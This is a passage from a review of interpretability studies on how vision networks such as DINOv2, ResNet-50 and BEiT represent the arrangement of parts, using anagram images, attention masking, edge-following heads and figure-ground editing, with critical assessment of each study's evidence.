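Doshi and colleagues propose that some kinds of general training also reward the use of arrangement. DINOv2 learns by making its output for a small crop of a picture match another network's output for a larger crop. To do this well, it has to relate the small crop to the rest of the scene. Training with captions may have a similar effect, because a crop has to match a description of the whole picture. Doshi and colleagues argue that the masked autoencoder's task, filling in missing pixels, is too local to be enough by itself.

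Their evidence for this proposal is correlational, because the networks they compared also differ in size and training images. Two other results count against a simple version of it. The best ViT-B/16 with rotary encoding was trained on category labels, yet it named both animals in 38 pairs, only six fewer than DINOv2-B/14, a difference that could be due to chance. A masked autoencoder also did better than people on the odd-one-out test by Wen and colleagues. To test the proposal properly, researchers would need to train the same design on the same images and change only the training objective.

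### In which layers does arrangement appear?

Jang and colleagues looked for units that respond to letters or to arrangements in a ResNet-50 trained on the combined task. For each unit they found the 20 images that activated it most and checked how consistently these came from the same class. The sensitivity score is

S = 1 − H / log₂ 4

where H is the entropy of the classes among the 20 images, and 4 is the number of classes. If all 20 images belong to one class, H is 0 and S is 1. If they are divided equally among the four classes, H is 2 and S is 0. If half come from one class and half from another, H is 1 and S is 0.5.

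Units in the early layers had low sensitivity and responded somewhat more to letters than to arrangement. In later layers, sensitivity increased and shifted towards arrangement. Likewise, images with the same letters had similar embeddings in early layers, while those with the same arrangement did in later layers. Networks trained only on the local task remained more sensitive to letters in every layer.

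Part of this order follows from the network's design. The first filters of a ResNet-50 cover 7 by 7 pixels, less than one letter, so units there could not respond to the arrangement of several letters however the network was trained. The results are also correlational, because Jang and colleagues did not remove the units that responded to arrangement and check whether the network needed them.

Arrangement can also matter early in a network. In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) found that AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 were more sensitive to the layout of a scene's objects in their early stages and more sensitive to the objects' identity in later stages.

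The two studies can both be right because "sensitive to arrangement" can mean different things. Early layers preserve an image-like grid, so moving an object changes many of their activations, even if no unit responds to how the objects are related. Training a network to name objects favors later layers that discard position. The network that Jang and colleagues examined was trained on patterns whose arrangement identified their class, which favors later layers that preserve arrangement.

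### How anagrams separate pieces from category

Doshi and colleagues traced the same question through networks with ordinary training. They measured the cosine similarity of embeddings in every layer for three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each kind:

| Pieces | Animals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | A wolf and an elephant from one anagram |
| Different | Different | A wolf and an elephant from different anagrams |
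| Different | Same | Two wolves from different anagrams |

A layer that responds mainly to the pieces should respond most similarly to the two images from one anagram, while a layer that responds mainly to the animal should respond most similarly to the two wolves.

In EVA-CLIP G/14, one of the two networks with the highest Configural Shape Score, images with the same pieces were the most similar in the early layers. Just after the midpoint, the two wolves became more similar than unrelated animals, and in later layers they were more similar than the wolf and elephant made from the same pieces. By the final layers, sharing pieces made no difference to similarity. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces remained the most similar through to the output, and two pictures of the same animal were only slightly more similar than pictures of different animals.

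Jang and colleagues found a shift from letters to arrangement in a network with the same design as ResNet-50. The design therefore permits such a shift, but training on ImageNet did not produce one for anagrams. The stimuli differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. A fairer comparison would test an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on anagrams, train it further on a separate set of anagrams, and then repeat the test.

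Doshi and colleagues summarised the similarities with two measures:

- Component influence is the similarity of images that share pieces but show different animals, minus the similarity of images that share neither.
- Category influence is how much more similar images of the same animal are than images of different animals.

They then correlated both measures with the Configural Shape Score.

| Networks and layer | Component influence | Category influence |
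|---|---|---|
| All networks, last layer | −0.70 | 0.80 |
| All networks, penultimate layer | −0.57 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 networks | −0.86 | 0.94 |

Networks that score well on anagrams tend to represent the pieces less and the animals more. The correlations in the last layer are partly inevitable, however, because the label comes from this layer, and a network cannot label both animals correctly if its outputs for the two images of an anagram are nearly the same. The correlations in the penultimate layer are more informative, but those for DINOv2 come from only eight closely related networks.

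Category influence can also reflect features other than arrangement. Two wolves made of different pieces may still have similar ears, and a network that recognised the ears would represent the two pictures as similar. The measure shows that a network groups pictures by category, but not which features it uses.

### What happens when patches can't attend to distant patches?

To obtain causal evidence, Doshi and colleagues changed how attention works in a trained network. In one block (layer) at a time, they applied a mask that set some of the attention weights between patches to zero. They measured distance by counting horizontal and vertical steps between patches and compared two conditions, each with a radius of one or two steps:

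- Attend inside: each patch can receive information only from patches within the radius.
- Attend outside: each patch can receive information only from patches beyond the radius.

The mask did not apply to the class token, an extra list of numbers that combines information from all the patches and that the network uses to choose its label. After masking one block, they measured the Configural Shape Score and how much the class token had changed.

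The paper compares DINOv2-B/14, which scores well on anagrams, with the standard ViT-B/16, which does not. In DINOv2, restricting each patch's attention to its neighbours greatly changed the class token and lowered the score. The effect was strongest in the middle blocks, so the graphs are U-shaped. Restricting attention to distant patches had little or no effect. In ViT-B/16, restricting attention to neighbours did less damage. The paper plots these results but does not give the size of the drops in its text.

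Doshi and colleagues suggest that early blocks process each patch fairly locally, middle blocks revise this information using the rest of the image, and late blocks combine the results. The masking shows that DINOv2 depends on the middle blocks, but their account of what each stage does goes beyond the evidence.

The difference between DINOv2 and ViT-B/16 is also less informative than it appears. The two networks had different training images, objectives and patch sizes. ViT-B/16 initially got only 17 pairs right, so its score had less room to fall. The change in the class token was not limited by that low starting score, but it was also smaller in ViT-B/16.

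### Is long-range attention "necessary and sufficient"?

Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention beyond two patches is "necessary and sufficient" to determine both the class token and the Configural Shape Score. The experiment supports necessity better than sufficiency.

When the researchers removed short-range attention from one of DINOv2-B/14's twelve blocks, the other eleven could still exchange information between neighbouring patches. The lack of damage shows only that the network can do without short-range attention in any single block. Showing that long-range attention is sufficient would require removing short-range attention from all twelve blocks and finding that the score stays high.

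The evidence for necessity is stronger, because the score fell when only one of the middle blocks lost its long-range attention, and the remaining blocks did not make up for the loss. But there are three reasons for caution about what exactly was necessary:

1. The masks remove very different amounts of information. DINOv2-B/14 divides the image into 256 patches, and a patch away from the edges has 13 patches within two steps, counting itself. The inside mask therefore blocks 243 patches and the outside mask blocks only 13. Even if distance made no difference to the network, blocking 95 percent of the patches would probably do more damage than blocking 5 percent. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches at random distances would be a fairer comparison.
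2. "Long-range" begins at a short distance. Each patch is 14 pixels wide and each piece of an anagram is 64 pixels wide, so two patches can be three or four steps apart and still belong to the same piece. The inside mask therefore disrupts how the network processes a single piece as well as how it relates one piece to another.
3. The damage may not be specific to arrangement. The class token changed along with the score, so the mask may have made the network worse at recognising anything. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary photographs with the same mask would show whether anagrams suffer more.

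In a second experiment, added in the final version of the paper, the researchers removed attention beyond two patches from either every block up to a given one or every block after it. They tested DINOv2 networks of four sizes and ViT-B/16. The final class token changed most steeply as the masking reached the middle blocks. This strengthens the case that long-range attention matters most there, including in networks with many more blocks.

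This experiment does not fill the gap in the argument for sufficiency, because the researchers again removed only long-range attention and never removed short-range attention from many blocks. The paper describes the result as a drop in the Configural Shape Score, but the published graphs show only how similar the class token is to its original value, and a large change in the class token does not always change the label.

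### Attention heads that follow a continuous edge

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, studied individual attention heads within the layers of vision transformers. They asked whether particular heads help a network use a continuous edge running through two patches to work out that both belong to the same object.

They began with images of two identical blobs, placed 5 to 12 pixels apart so that distance alone would not be a reliable cue. For each layer, they trained a classifier to decide whether two patches came from the same blob. If x and y are the patches' activations, the classifier computes

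probability of same object = σ(xWyᵀ + b)

where W and b are learned and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. They then tested the classifier on whole blobs and on scrambled versions. To break up the edge, they either rotated each patch on the spot or moved an object's patches around within the area it covered. The table gives the best accuracy across layers, taking the better of the two scrambled versions. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

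| Network | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 6.1 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 points |
| Masked autoencoder ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 11.7 points |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 10.8 points |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 11.9 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 7.6 points |

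With open curves in place of blobs, the differences were between 9.4 and 16.6 points. Continuity therefore seems to help, but accuracy on the scrambled blobs was still well above chance, so other cues such as proximity account for much of the performance. Some of the difference may also arise because the classifiers were trained only on whole objects, which made the scrambled ones unfamiliar. Training a second set of classifiers on scrambled objects would show how much.

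To find the heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori moved one patch on the edge of a blob in and out of line with its neighbours. They divided the attention the patch received from its neighbours by the attention it received after a quarter-turn. A ratio of 8 means a head gives the patch eight times as much attention when the patch continues the edge as when it is turned. Most of the heads with high ratios were in the first four layers, and their attention peaked when the edge lined up exactly. Each head's ratio was fairly consistent across blobs, curves and ImageNet objects, with an average correlation of 0.66. Untrained networks had no such heads beyond the first layer, so the networks must have learned this behaviour.

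Because these measurements are correlational, the researchers also looked for causal evidence. They took the five heads with the highest ratios and replaced each head's output with its average, which removes whatever the head contributes about a particular image. In every network, there was a layer where this lowered the classifier's accuracy more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each network, this difference was also usually larger than when they removed random heads from the same layer.

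The size of this effect is uncertain. Tartaglini and Lepori show the drops in accuracy only in graphs, and the main graph uses each network's most selective layer, which favours large differences. They call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". They measured the accuracy of an added classifier. The heads appear to contribute to information about which patches belong together, but nobody has shown that removing them changes how the network labels an image.

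The continuity heads connect neighbouring patches, while the attention that mattered most in DINOv2 covered longer distances in later blocks. Early layers might join short stretches of edge into contours, and later layers might relate these contours to each other. Removing the continuity heads from DINOv2 and measuring its Configural Shape Score would test whether the score depends on them.

### Can a change to one head alter which side of an edge is the object?

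People looking at an outline have to decide which side belongs to the object and which to the background. This is called figure-ground organisation, and people tend to see the convex side as the object. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, looked for the source of a similar tendency in BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches.

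One test used 10,000 images of darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side. The test hid the notch and had BEiT fill in the hidden area. BEiT usually filled it with black, which completed the triangle, rather than with white, which would have restored the notch.

BEiT fills in each patch by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes, and every attention head adds something to the scores of these codes. Arnold and Gröbner could therefore estimate each head's direct contribution:

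contribution = amount added to the black codes − amount added to the white codes

A positive value favours the triangle. The total stayed close to zero until the last layer, where it shifted towards the triangle, though the size of the shift varied greatly between images. One head in the first layer, L0H9, consistently favoured the triangle by a small amount. A head in a later layer favoured the notch.

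A head in the first layer can also affect the result by changing what later layers compute, so these contributions do not show what would happen without it. Arnold and Gröbner therefore multiplied the output of L0H9 by different amounts. When they reduced it to 0.3 times its normal strength, BEiT's predictions moved from closer to the complete triangle to closer to the notched dart. They call this shift reliable, but do not report the share of the 10,000 images in which the completion changed or how far the predictions moved on average.

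This is causal evidence that L0H9 affects how BEiT fills in the notch, but it doesn't yet show that the head is specifically responsible for a preference for convex shapes. Weakening a head in the first layer could disrupt how the network processes the whole image, and if the disrupted network tended to fill any gap with white, it would appear to restore the notch. One check would be to hide part of the dart's solid interior, which the network with the head weakened should still fill with black.

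Arnold and Gröbner also tried several heads and multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, so they had many chances to find a combination that worked. The result would be more convincing if they tested the chosen head and multiplier on new shapes and reported what the same change does to other heads. They acknowledge that they examined only one network and only artificial shapes, and plan to extend the work to more natural images.
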